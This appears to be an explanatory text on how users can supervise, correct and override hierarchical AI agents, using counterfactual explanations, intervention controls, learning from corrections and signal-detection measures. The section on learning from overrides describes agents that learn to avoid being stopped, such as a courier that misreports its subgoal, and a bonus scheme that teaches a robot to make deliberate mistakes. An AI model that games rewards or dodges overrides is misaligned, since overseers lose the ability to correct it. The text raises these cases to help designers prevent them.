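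The options being compared may share a mistake. If someone gave the courier the wrong address, both doors lead to the wrong place, and an explanation that only compares their times, 11 minutes and 12, doesn't show the user the address. The designer can address this by showing the overall goal once, at the start of the trip.

The display also needs a rule for picking the foil when the user hasn't asked about one. The obvious choice is the option the agent rates second best. For the courier robot, this is the east door, which happens to be the right answer. But if the robot also overrated the dock, at 8.5 instead of 6, the message would compare the west door with the dock and never mention the east door. Users should therefore be able to pick the foil themselves.

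### What would have changed the robot's choice

*Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) describes a robot that explains a decision by calculating what it would have had to believe to choose an alternative the user names. In one example, the robot is in an unfamiliar university building, looking for a place about 100 metres to its left. It enters a classroom, although most people would follow the hallway. It explains that it would have followed the hallway if it had put the chance of the classroom leading to the goal at 10 per cent instead of 90, and the chance of the hallway leading there at 95 per cent instead of 75. The user can see that the 90 per cent estimate is a mistake, because classrooms are usually dead ends.

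The robot uses a planner that Stein, Bradley and Roy (2018) introduced in *Learning over Subgoals for Efficient Navigation of Structured, Unknown Environments*. It maps the space it has seen, and every boundary between open floor and unseen space is a possible subgoal. If it picks one, it goes there and explores what lies beyond, which either leads to the goal or turns out to be a dead end. The expected cost of trying subgoal a first is

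Q(a) = D + P × R_S + (1 − P) × [R_E + min Q(a′)].

- D is the distance to the boundary through space the robot has already mapped.
- P is the probability that the region beyond leads to the goal.
- R_S is the expected cost of reaching the goal from there if it does.
- R_E is the expected cost of exploring the region if it doesn't.
- min Q(a′) is the cost of the best remaining subgoal, starting from the dead end.

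These are costs, so the robot picks the subgoal with the lowest Q. A neural network estimates P, R_S and R_E for each subgoal from a panoramic image and the positions of the goal and the subgoal. The robot then moves a short way, updates its map and recalculates, so it may change its subgoal at any step. Its upper level is a planner, like the one in Das and colleagues' kitchen, but this planner relies on learned estimates, so it can make mistakes that nobody inserted.

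#### A case with two subgoals

Suppose the classroom and the hallway are each 5 metres from the robot and 10 metres from each other, and the goal is 100 metres beyond whichever one leads to it. Exploring a dead end costs 20 metres in the classroom and 60 in the hallway. To keep the sums short, assume that if the robot's first choice is a dead end, the other is certain to lead to the goal. With the robot's estimates of 90 and 75 per cent, the costs are

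Q(classroom) = 5 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (20 + 10 + 100) = 108

Q(hallway) = 5 + 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (60 + 10 + 100) = 122.5.

The robot enters the classroom because it estimates that doing so will shorten its trip by 14.5 metres. If the true probabilities are 10 and 95 per cent, the average trip is 132 metres if it enters and 108.5 metres if it doesn't, so the mistake adds 23.5 metres on average.

To explain the choice, the program has to close the apparent difference of 14.5 metres. If we hold the distances fixed, the difference is

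Q(hallway) − Q(classroom) = 40 + 30 × P(classroom) − 70 × P(hallway).

Lowering the classroom's probability by one percentage point therefore closes the gap between the two costs by 0.3 metres, and raising the hallway's by one point closes it by 0.7. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each number a little, in proportion to its effect on the result, so here it changes the two probabilities in a ratio of 3 to 7. Both costs reach 110.25 metres when the classroom is at 82.5 per cent and the hallway at 92.5, and just beyond that point the robot chooses the hallway. The message would then be: "Hallway, if the classroom were less likely to lead to the goal (82%, down from 90%) and the hallway more likely (93%, up from 75%)."

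The new figures are the nearest ones that would change the decision. A user who took 82 per cent as a corrected estimate would still be far from the true 10 per cent. To find the mistake, she should look at the old figures, which the robot used.

Stein's program adjusts the weights of the neural network that produces the probabilities, rather than adjusting the probabilities directly. It stops when the robot's preference switches, and the explanation reports how much the estimates have changed by then.

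#### Keeping the message short

Each subgoal has three quantities, so a robot with a dozen unexplored boundaries would have 36 changes to report. Stein limits the message to the four most important quantities. A quantity's importance is how much it helps close the gap between the two costs in one small step of gradient descent. The program then uses only those four to update the network.

Importance here means influence on the decision, so an important estimate may be nearly right while a less important one is badly wrong. In the example, the change in the hallway's probability closes about 84 per cent of the gap (70² ÷ (30² + 70²)). If the message had room for only one quantity, the user would read that the robot would have chosen the hallway at 96 per cent, up from 75. She would not see the classroom's 90 per cent, which is by far the worse estimate. She might even side with the robot,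 since she may well think 96 per cent is too high for the hallway. A display could reduce this risk by always including the current probabilities of both subgoals, whatever their importance.

The other quantities also change a little, because the same network produces all of them, and the message doesn't report those changes. Stein argues that the explanation is still accurate, because adjusting the network until the four quantities reach their stated values would change the robot's choice. A user who put only those four values into the equation might get a different result.

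Stein uses a simple template to turn the numbers into sentences. One explanation in his maze experiment lists four changes. The largest is a drop from 98 to 36 per cent in the chance that the robot's preferred subgoal leads to the goal. The other three are small, such as a cost that rises from 5.7 to 6.0 metres. Stein suggests that words without exact figures might be easier to read, but leaves this for studies with people. Omitting the figures would shorten the message but also remove the 98 per cent that exposes the error.

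#### Results without a human reader

Stein trained the robot with the same procedure that produces the explanations. At each step during training, a program that could see the whole map indicated the best subgoal. The procedure then adjusted the network one step towards the explanation of why the robot had not chosen that subgoal. In simulated university buildings, the trained robot travelled 9.1 per cent less on average than a simple planner that assumes all unseen space is empty. The reduction was 6.8 per cent when training used all the quantities instead of the top four, and 5.1 per cent when it did not use the explanation procedure.

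Stein treats these figures as an objective measure of how good the explanations are. They show that the changes contain useful information for a neural network, which can learn from thousands of small adjustments, but a user has to make sense of one message.

A second experiment is closer to supervision. Stein took the 50 trials in which the trained robot did worst relative to the simple planner. In each trial, the program found the longest stretch in which the robot disagreed with the oracle, generated an explanation at the start of that stretch, and applied the changes to the network for the rest of the trial.

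| Planner | Average distance | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained robot, no intervention | 124.24 | – |
| Intervention with four quantities | 93.77 | 37 of 50 |
| Intervention with all quantities | 92.81 | 43 of 50 |
| Simple planner | 85.05 | – |

A single intervention per trial removed about four-fifths of the robot's disadvantage, but the robot would still have done better on these 50 trials with no learning at all. Some interventions failed because the adjustments became too small to change the robot's choice, or because they implied impossible values such as a negative cost. These failures were more common with four quantities than with all of them. Over all the test trials in these buildings, the interventions with four quantities raised the improvement over the simple planner from 9.1 to 12.7 per cent.

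In this experiment, the oracle determined when the robot was going wrong and which subgoal was better, which is the hardest part of a supervisor's job. A human supervisor would have to notice the mistake before correcting it. The program applied every change it could generate, and nobody read the explanations. The experiment shows that the changes named in an explanation can correct a robot once someone knows it needs correcting.

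#### When the estimates don't mean what they say

Stein warns that the estimates may mislead users. The planner assumes that exploring a region reveals all of it and that the building has no loops, and neither is always true. To perform well anyway, the network may learn to give some subgoals an artificially high probability, so that the robot doesn't pass by a possible route. A user who reads "90%" will naturally take it to mean that nine such regions in ten lead to the goal.

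A designer can check the network's estimates by collecting all the regions it rated at about 90 per cent and counting how many led to the goal. Suppose only 60 per cent did. The robot still uses the 90 per cent figure to choose, so the user needs to see it to understand the choice, but on its own it would mislead the user about the building. The display could show both figures: "Planning figure 90%; regions like this lead to the goal 60% of the time."

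The explanation also doesn't show why the network gave the classroom 90 per cent. The network receives only the image taken when the robot discovered the boundary. *Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty with Non-Local Information Informed Predictions* (2023), which builds on the same planner, points out that a good prediction may depend on something in another part of the building. If the robot passed a sign to the hallway ten metres earlier, a user who remembers the sign has good reason to distrust the estimate.

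#### Whether people can use counterfactuals

Tests with people give mixed results. In *ACTER* (2024), participants saw a simulated car crash on a highway and explanations of how different earlier actions would have changed the outcome. These explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failure. The paper notes that participants had to reason about a long chain of states and actions. A message about one choice between two subgoals requires less reasoning, but that doesn't prove it works. The answers to "why not" questions that Boggess and colleagues tested in 2026 helped people predict what agents would do, but the study didn't test whether they helped people catch mistakes.

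A counterfactual is most useful if the user can act on it. According to the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, typical examples of counterfactual explanations tell the recipient what to change to get the outcome she wants, but in robotics it makes little sense to suggest changing the state that the robot faces. The user of Stein's robot can't make the hallway more likely to lead to the goal, and few people could say whether 93 per cent is a fair estimate. The courier's message is easier to act on because it includes a quantity the user may know, the time from the west door to delivery. If the display lets her replace the 7 minutes with 11, the value of the west door drops from 9 to 5 and the robot chooses the east door.

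## Letting the user intervene

Changing the courier robot's estimate from 7 minutes to 11 is an unusually precise correction, because it fixes the mistake itself. Most controls change what the agent does now but leave its estimates alone, so the agent may go back to the rejected choice as soon as it can.

### Rejecting a single action

The narrowest intervention is to block or adjust one action without changing the subgoal. The lower level then looks for another way to reach it. If the user stops the courier from driving west along one wall of the corridor, it will drive west along the other. In Das and colleagues' kitchen, the user rejects a recommendation by doing something else. If she only dismissed it, the kitchen would stay the same, and the planner would probably recommend the same action again.

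Correcting single actions works best when the subgoal is right and the movement is slightly off. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision-language-action models in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A program adds a small push in that direction, at that time, to the robot's own movements, and the robot then carries on alone. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, such corrections raised its success at picking up and placing an object from 10 out of 30 attempts to all 30 in each of two test conditions. They didn't help with folding a shirt or stacking boxes, where the robot never got past the first step.

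The researchers also sorted the failures of two models in simulation. In just 22 to 23 per cent of the failed instructions, the robot reached the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move. In the rest, it misread the instruction, picked the wrong object or abandoned the job partway, and a user can't indicate "the other bowl" with a push. The exact shares are uncertain because one person did all the sorting and the researchers wrote the corrections themselves. Whatever the shares, a user who spots a wrong subgoal needs a broader control than a push.

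### Ending the option early

If the user ends the current option, the upper level chooses again from the same estimates, so the courier would set off west again. The designer can prevent this by excluding the rejected option for a while, but has to decide for how long.

Under call-and-return, the user needs to exclude the west door from only one choice, because the robot then follows its second choice, the east door, to the end. If the robot instead chooses again at every step, the exclusion must last slightly longer than half a minute. After half a minute of driving east, the robot is 4.5 minutes from the west door and 5.5 from the east door, and by its own estimates the rest of the trip would take 11.5 minutes through either one (4.5 + 7 or 5.5 + 6). A permanent exclusion would stop the robot from using the west door even after someone had unlocked the gate.

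Excluding only the rejected option may also not be enough, because an agent that has learned several nearly identical options can pick another one like it. A user who presses a stop button tells the agent only that its choice was wrong. The agent still picks the replacement using its own estimates, which may be wrong about the other options too.

### Choosing another subgoal

The user can avoid that problem by naming the replacement. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) let people do this with a two-armed robot whose upper level sends short commands in words to its lower level. The user says "stop" and then gives her own command, which goes straight to the lower level. These corrections raised success by 25 to 50 percentage points, depending on the stage, when the robot packed three items into a bag, and by 15 to 25 points when it cleaned a plate. The people giving the corrections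 had no background in robotics or computer science.

The user's command replaces the upper level's only temporarily. The upper level issues a new command every four seconds, and if it still misjudges the situation, it may repeat the command the user rejected. A display could show how old the current subgoal is and whether the user or the agent set it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends tracking a subgoal's age to identify outdated guidance.

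Even with the corrections, the robot was far from perfect, and Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress would require improving the lower level. Newer systems have the same problem. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* describes a robot whose lower level doesn't recognise a screw, so it grasps something else each time the upper level commands "grasp the screw". Choosing the subgoal again doesn't help, because it was already correct.

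### Editing the subgoal

A user can also edit part of a subgoal, for instance by moving a target position or rewording a command. For the screw, the same paper suggests "move up and left", which would probably work because the robot doesn't have to recognise anything to follow it. Editing gives the user more freedom than choosing from a list, but it also lets her ask for something impossible. If she drags the courier's target two metres across a map, it may end up on the other side of a wall.

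People can also make a good plan worse by editing it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people using a language-model assistant that wrote a plan for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and then carried it out. About half the participants could add, delete, split or reword steps before the assistant carried out the plan. Three of the six plans started with a perfect quality score of 5, but their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 when participants could edit them.

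Editing did help with one plan that had combined two transactions in a single step, which led the assistant to carry out only one of them. The plan's score rose from 2.0 to about 2.35, and the success rate rose from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. Many participants trusted the flawed plans as they were. Editing also increased mental demand and frustration. These plans were written in words rather than chosen by a trained upper level, but the same risk arises whenever users can edit a subgoal that was already fine.

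### Taking over for a number of steps

The broadest intervention is for the user to control the agent herself for a while. The agent then resumes from where she leaves it, with its policy unchanged. If she drives the courier east for only 20 seconds, she achieves nothing, because it will turn round as soon as it regains control. She may also leave an agent in a state it never encountered in training, where its choices could be worse than before.

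Menkes and colleagues formalise the decision to take over. They adapted a model from Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, in which an outside observer may end an episode and the agent learns to allow for that. In the newer version the agent no longer learns, and the question is how to help the person. The problem is a Markov decision process with four additions:

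- c, the cost of each takeover
- h, the number of steps it lasts
- the human's policy
- the agent's policy

Both policies are fixed, and either may be suboptimal. If all these quantities were known, a program could calculate the best moments to take over by treating the takeover as an option. Let W(s) be the most that the two can achieve together from state s. Then W(s) is the larger of

E[r₁ + γW(s₁)], if the agent acts, and

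E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰW(sₕ)] − c, if the human takes over.

People can't make this comparison well because they usually don't know the agent's policy, which determines the first line. Menkes and colleagues therefore try to pick the set of past episodes that will most improve the user's later takeovers. Testing every possible set on people would be impractical, so they propose three scores that a computer can calculate. One favours sets that reduce uncertainty about the agent's values, and another favours sets from which a program can reconstruct those values accurately. The third, which they tested, measures how well the set predicts the agent's actions:

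score(S) = average of log P_S(a | s) over episodes that are not in the set.

Here P_S is the probability that a classifier trained only on the set S assigns to the agent's actual action a in state s. There are too many sets to score them all, so a genetic algorithm starts with random sets and repeatedly recombines those that score well.

In the experiment, a simulated car drove well in three lanes of a highway, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or only brake. Each of 160 participants watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Five pairs had a correct answer, and participants who had watched the high-scoring set did better on those (p = 0.02).

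This is evidence that the choice of episodes matters, but the task left out much of the formal problem. Participants never drove the car, so the task did not involve c or h. They also had to choose exactly one scene from each pair, so they could not intervene too often or too rarely. Another difficulty, found in a pilot study, was that people who had seen the agent crash tended to associate it with crashes, regardless of its speed or how it usually changed lanes.

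The car had no subgoals to display. With a hierarchical agent, a faithful subgoal message would tell the user some of what she doesn't know about the agent's next few steps when she has to decide whether to intervene.

### When overriding pays

Suppose that 15 per cent of an agent's choices are bad. Overruling a bad choice gains 3 points, overruling a good one loses 2, and every override costs another 0.5 points in time and effort. The user wrongly overrules 6 per cent of the good choices. If she detects a share d of the bad ones, the average gain per decision, compared with leaving the agent alone, is

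0.15 × d × (3 − 0.5) − 0.85 × 0.06 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.375d − 0.1275.

She breaks even at d = 0.34. Below that, the team would do better if she never intervened. All these rates are invented, but they show how much the value of intervening depends on details that a detection rate doesn't measure.

| What the user does | Gain per decision |
|---|---|
| Detects 30% of bad choices and picks the best option | −0.015 |
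| Detects 60% and picks the best option | +0.0975 |
| Detects 60%, but wrongly overrules 11% of good choices | −0.009 |
| Detects 60%, but only 5% of the agent's choices are bad | −0.0675 |
| Detects 60%, but picks the second-best option | −0.0825 |
| Detects every bad choice, but picks the second-best option | −0.0525 |

An explanation that raises detection of bad choices from 30 to 60 per cent therefore adds 0.1125 points per decision, provided it doesn't also make the user suspicious of good choices. As the agent improves, the user has fewer bad choices to catch and more good ones to override by mistake. If only 5 per cent of choices were bad, letting the user intervene would lose 0.0175 points per decision even if they caught every bad choice.

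The last two rows assume that the second-best option is 1 point better than the agent's choice, as the charging dock is for the courier. After the 0.5-point penalty for overriding, the user gains 0.5 points by picking the second-best option, compared with 2.5 for the best, which is too little to make up for her mistaken overrides. If she detects 60 per cent of the bad choices, then to break even she has to pick the best option in about 46 per cent of her corrections and the second-best in the rest. A display that helps her see that "west door" is wrong should therefore also help her find the best alternative.

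Kwon and colleagues observed a loss of this kind when they applied one correction to all 50 recorded attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, 9 failures and 41 successes. The correction fixed 5 of the failures but caused 8 of the successes to fail, although it would have looked like a clear improvement if they had applied it only to the failures.

### How good people's corrections are

When Stein corrected his robot's worst trials, the corrections came from a program that could see the whole map. People's corrections are less reliable. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people with experience of operating robots supervise a simulated robot arm. Each worked on three tasks while the robot was learning, and could take control with a 3D mouse at any time. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score every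 action:

suboptimality = (steps to the goal after this action) ÷ (steps to the goal after the best action).

People's actions scored an average of 3.16 during takeovers, compared with 1.91 when they demonstrated the task, where 1 is ideal. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person stepped in. The person's action was still better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

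Part of the shortfall may arise because the user and the policy prefer different good solutions. An object can be grasped from the left or the right, for example, and an action that suits one grasp can score badly against a policy that prefers the other. Steering an arm with a mouse is also harder than picking a subgoal such as "east door" from a list. The figures therefore apply most directly to takeovers, and a user who chooses subgoals might do better.

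The timing of the takeovers matters just as much for wrong subgoals. People stepped in after the robot had stopped making progress for a while. They did not react to single bad actions, which were about as common when they stepped in as when they didn't. The courier drives smoothly all the way to the west door, so a user who waits for visible trouble will act too late. A subgoal message might prompt her to act sooner, but the participants saw only camera views of the robot, so the study doesn't show whether it would.

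### Learning from overrides

If the agent doesn't learn from an override, the user has to repeat it every time the same mistake occurs. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that when a person pushes a robot by hand under shared control, the push changes the robot's present movement but not its long-term behaviour. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, store each spoken correction as a written rule that the robot's program uses in later tasks. Six people taught a robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then to stand a box upright on a shelf. The second task needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial with the rules from the first, compared with 4.67 without them. Three of the six people didn't have to correct the robot at all.

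The agent also has to update the right level when a user corrects it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a scheme in which the trainer approves a step if both the subgoal and the action are right. If the subgoal is wrong, she supplies a better one, and if only the action is wrong, she supplies a better action. An ordinary override doesn't show which of the two was wrong. If a user stops the courier on its way to the east door because it is driving through the canteen, an update to the upper level would teach it to avoid the east door, even though that was the correct destination. The display could let her indicate with one tap whether she objected to the destination or the route.

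Shi and colleagues retrained only the upper level on their users' commands. The training data included the two seconds before each interruption, to allow for human reaction time. The robot's success rate at packing the bag without help then rose by 20 to 45 percentage points, depending on the stage, and the robot began to give itself corrections such as "open the gripper wider".

This kind of retraining teaches the agent to copy the user's commands, which works well if the commands are good. *Q-OIL* uses them as hints instead, because the commands its users gave when they took over often weren't good. The robot gets a small bonus for each corrected step, so it tries similar actions more often, but the reward for the task determines which actions it keeps.

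A bonus can easily backfire. Suppose the courier gets 1 bonus point whenever the user redirects it, and that redirecting takes no time. Choosing the east door is worth 8 points. Choosing the west door and being sent east is worth 8 + 1 = 9, so the robot learns to start with a mistake. The researchers prevent this by keeping two value estimates. One counts only the task's reward, and the other adds the bonus b to the corrected step alone:

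Q_bonus(s, a) = r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The estimate without bonuses determines everything after the corrected step, as well as the value of any earlier choice that led to that step. In the example, starting towards the west door is then worth at most 8.

On a real two-armed robot, this method put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50 per cent of trials, while a method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with copying the corrections never succeeded. This method also needed human control for 18.1 per cent of the training steps, compared with 25.2 per cent for the other. In simulation, copying was competitive when the supervisor was perfect.

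Treating an override as a hint makes sense for training, but the agent still has to obey it when it happens. Training can undermine that obedience too. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that some common learning algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid changes that lower their reward. A courier trained with the second kind of algorithm might learn that users stop it when it announces "west door" but not "charging dock", and name the dock first. The designer has to choose the algorithm with this in mind, and repeat the replacement test after training on overrides.

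### Showing users what their corrections changed

Users may not notice when their corrections have made an agent worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, a program picked a replacement from a bank of trained agents, choosing the candidate that agreed with the most corrections so far. Most participants then watched the old and new agents side by side and decided which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could do harm, and it often did. Among participants who received every update automatically, only 65 per cent of updates improved the average score across 18 different grids.

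Many participants nevertheless assumed that their feedback had helped. When an update was harmful overall, those who watched both agents on the grid they had just corrected chose the better agent 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who watched the agents on the grid where their scores differed most were right 72.7 per cent of the time. Participants found the grid they had corrected better at showing how their feedback had changed the agent, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have picked the less useful display.

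If an agent learns from overrides, the user's approval after a replay is weak evidence that the agent has improved. The system should test each update in situations other than the one the user corrected, and keep the old policy in case it has to revert.

Even the situation where an update changes the score most can mislead the user. Suppose the courier's user keeps sending it east because the gate is locked, and it learns to go east every day. This update gains 3 points on a day when the gate is locked. When the gate is open, it loses 1 point, because the east door is worth 8 and the west door is worth 9. If the gate is locked one day in five, the update loses 1 point overall every five days (3 − 4), but the largest difference is the gain of 3 on the locked day. The display should therefore show how often each situation occurs alongside the comparison.

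## Testing whether users reject more bad recommendations

These controls help only if the user decides, at the right moment, that the agent has chosen badly. Only an experiment can show whether seeing a subgoal leads users to reject more of the agent's choices, and whether the choices they reject are bad ones. The most direct experiment is the kitchen study, which Das and colleagues released as a preprint in 2022 and published at a conference on intelligent user interfaces in 2023. Its adviser was a planner with inserted errors, so the study is a good model for testing a trained hierarchical agent but doesn't replace such a test.

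### How the kitchen experiment worked

The 105 participants, split into seven groups of 15, cooked a list of meals, each with its own delivery time. Six groups had an adviser that recommended the next action, and the seventh played without advice. Of the six, two groups saw only the action, two also saw a causal link, and two also saw the subgoal, which was the meal that the action served. In each pair, one group's adviser was always right and the other's was faulty.

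The faulty adviser started from an optimal plan. In about 15 per cent of its recommendations, the researchers replaced the action the user needed next with an action for a later meal. Participants were new to the task and knew the adviser could make mistakes. After two games with advice, everyone played a last game without it, as if the system had broken down.

Das and colleagues measured performance in three ways:

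- Plan cost is the total cost of the actions a user takes to complete the meals. Lower is better.
- Optimal action conformance is the share of good recommendations that she follows.
- Suboptimal action avoidance is the share of bad recommendations that she doesn't follow.

Suppose a user receives 17 good recommendations and 3 bad ones. She follows 15 of the good ones and rejects 2 of the bad ones. Her conformance is 15/17, or 88 per cent, and her avoidance is 2/3, or 67 per cent.

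Neither rate means much alone, because a user can avoid every bad recommendation by ignoring the adviser, or conform to every good one by always obeying it. A user who rejects a bad action also gets full credit for avoidance even if she then does something worse. Plan cost includes that second mistake, but it reflects the user's skill at cooking as well as her judgement of the advice.

### What the participants did

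Participants followed good recommendations about equally often whichever form the advice took. They avoided significantly more bad ones with subgoals, but in only one of the two games. In that game, comparing the subgoal group with the action-only group gave t(42) = −2.80, and comparing it with the causal-link group gave t(42) = −2.95. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, and the minus sign only reflects the order of subtraction. The 42 is the degrees of freedom, here the number of participants minus the number of groups. It fits the 45 participants in the three groups with the faulty adviser, the only people who received bad recommendations.

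Multiplying these t values by √(1/15 + 1/15), or about 0.37, for two groups of 15 gives the differences relative to the variation between users, which are 1.0 and 1.1 standard deviations. If users' avoidance rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, for example, the subgoals would have raised avoidance by about 30 points. That is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because the groups were so small. A rough 95 per cent interval for the comparison with action-only advice runs from 0.3 to 1.8 standard deviations.

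The second game doesn't narrow this down much, because a significant result in only one of the two games is about as likely with a moderate effect as with a large one. A comparison of two groups of 15 has about a 76 per cent chance of giving a significant result if the true effect is one standard deviation, and about a 26 per cent chance if it is half that. If the games are independent, the probability that exactly one gives a significant result is 36 per cent with the larger effect and 38 per cent with the smaller one. If the effect is moderate, the significant game also overestimates it, because a difference had to exceed about 0.74 standard deviations to count as significant.

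The same caution applies to conformance, meaning how often users followed good recommendations. With groups of 15, the study could easily have missed a modest drop. Such a drop could matter because good recommendations outnumbered bad ones by almost six to one.

#### Plan cost and the game without advice

Das and colleagues report that subgoal explanations also improved overall task performance, both while participants had the adviser and after they lost it. The tests behind this result are hard to reconstruct. A comparison of all seven groups should have 105 − 7 = 98 degrees of freedom, but the plan-cost tests have 95, 101 and 67. Merging the users of the good and the faulty adviser would leave four groups, which would explain the 101, but the other two values fit no obvious grouping. The avoidance result deserves more weight because it doesn't have this problem.

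Plan cost is the only one of the three measures that applies to the last game, since players had no advice to follow or avoid. If people who had read the subgoals cooked better once the messages were gone, they must have learned something about the task itself, such as how the actions belong together. They may then also have avoided bad recommendations because they had become better cooks, rather than because a meal's name exposed each error as it came up. A designer needs to know which happened, because if users learn the task from the messages, showing the messages during training may be enough, whereas if each message exposes its own error, the messages have to stay on the screen.

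An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the subgoals halfway through for some participants while the faulty adviser keeps making recommendations. If these participants' rate of avoiding bad recommendations stays high, they have learned the task. If it falls to the level of the action-only group, they were relying on the subgoals.

#### The preference study

In a separate study with 20 people, participants preferred subgoal explanations. This matters because people may switch off a display they dislike. But it is weak evidence that the explanations work, because people are poor judges of how much an explanation has helped them.

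*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that users' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how well they could identify an agent's goal. The researchers trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and had to pick its goal from the four. Participants also rated how well they understood each type of explanation and how easy it made the task. Neither rating correlated with how often they were right.

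### Why the errors suited subgoal labels

Every error in the kitchen experiment sent users to work on the wrong meal, and they could spot it by checking the meal named in the subgoal against the list of orders. Few errors, if any, would be easier to spot from a subgoal's name.

The adviser can also make an error while pursuing the right meal. For example, when a salad is due next, it might say "Serve the salad" before anyone has chopped the tomato, or recommend walking to the far counter when there is a free one nearby. In both cases the message would correctly name the salad, so a user who checked it against the list of orders would find nothing wrong. The label might even reassure her and make her less likely to avoid the bad recommendation. The experiment had no errors of this kind, so its avoidance rates don't show whether users catch bad execution, or options that the agent holds too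 long, drops too soon, lacks altogether or can't complete. It also didn't test wrong subgoals that sound plausible, such as the courier's west door.

The researchers defined the subgoals themselves, so they also didn't have to extract them or check that they were faithful, as they would have with a trained agent.

Participants who had been warned about errors probably read each recommendation more suspiciously than people who have used a system for months without trouble. Everyone with the faulty adviser had the same warning, so it can't explain the difference between the groups. But it may have made the difference larger, because a subgoal's name can only help people catch an error if they check the name.

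The game had a single optimal solution, which made scoring simple. In most tasks, several actions are equally good. If the adviser recommends chopping the tomato and the user chops the lettuce first, with no effect on the delivery time, simply counting followed recommendations would score this as a failure to conform. A fairer score would use the value gap and count a departure from the advice as a mistake only if it leads to a worse result.

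The errors were also unrelated to one another. The planner searched for a new plan after each error, so its next recommendation was probably good. A trained agent that misjudges the west door, however, will do so every time it stands in that corridor. Seeing the same error repeatedly could help the user catch it, or it could make the error harder to catch because she comes to regard it as normal.

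### Combining the two rates

Subgoal messages could raise avoidance simply by making users more suspicious of all advice. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell a signal from background noise, separates this from a real improvement in judgement. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. In the version that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use for advice, following a good recommendation is a hit and following a bad one is a false alarm. The discrimination score is

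d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28, and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. The hit rate is the same as conformance, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus avoidance. Since z(1 − x) = −z(x), the formula simplifies to

d′ = z(conformance) + z(avoidance).

A user who can't tell good advice from bad scores 0, whether she follows all of it, none of it or every second piece.

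The response bias measures her general readiness to accept advice:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

It is negative if she tends to accept recommendations and positive if she tends to reject them.

Suppose that without subgoals, users follow 90 per cent of good recommendations and avoid 30 per cent of bad ones. Then d′ = 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.8. If subgoals lead users to avoid 60 per cent of bad recommendations while still following 90 per cent of good ones, d′ = 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. The table compares this with a message that only makes users more suspicious. Its last column uses the invented figures from the discussion of overrides: 15 per cent of choices are bad, overruling a bad choice gains 3 points, overruling a good one loses 2, and every override subtracts another 0.5.

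| Effect of the message | Good advice followed | Bad advice avoided | d′ | c | Points gained per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subgoal shown | 90% | 30% | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.10 |
| Users tell good from bad more accurately | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.01 |
| Users reject more of everything | 70% | 60% | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.41 |

The suspicious users have the same d′ as users without subgoals, so they are no better at telling good advice from bad. An experimenter who looked only at avoidance would miss this and conclude that both messages worked equally well. But the suspicious users also lose four times as many points as users without subgoals, which d′ does not reflect. Even with the better message, the team barely breaks even, because out of 100 recommendations, users correctly reject 9 bad ones and wrongly reject 8.5 good ones. A report on such an experiment should therefore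 give both rates, d′, c, and the effect on the task.

#### When each user sees only a few bad recommendations

With an error rate of 15 per cent, a user who receives 20 recommendations sees about three bad ones. If she avoids all three, her false-alarm rate is 0, z(0) is minus infinity, and d′ can't be calculated. A common remedy is to add half a response to each count. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses it in this form:

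corrected rate = (responses + 0.5) ÷ (trials + 1).

For a user who follows 15 of 17 good recommendations and none of 3 bad ones, the corrected rates are 15.5/18 = 0.861 and 0.5/4 = 0.125, so d′ is about 2.2. It would be 1.4 if the user had followed one bad recommendation and 0.8 if the user had followed two. A single careless click therefore changes d′ by as much as showing the subgoals did in the example above.

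The scores of individual users are therefore very noisy, and the correction doesn't fix this. To reduce the noise, experimenters can show each user more bad recommendations, or analyze all the responses together with a statistical model that allows for differences between users.

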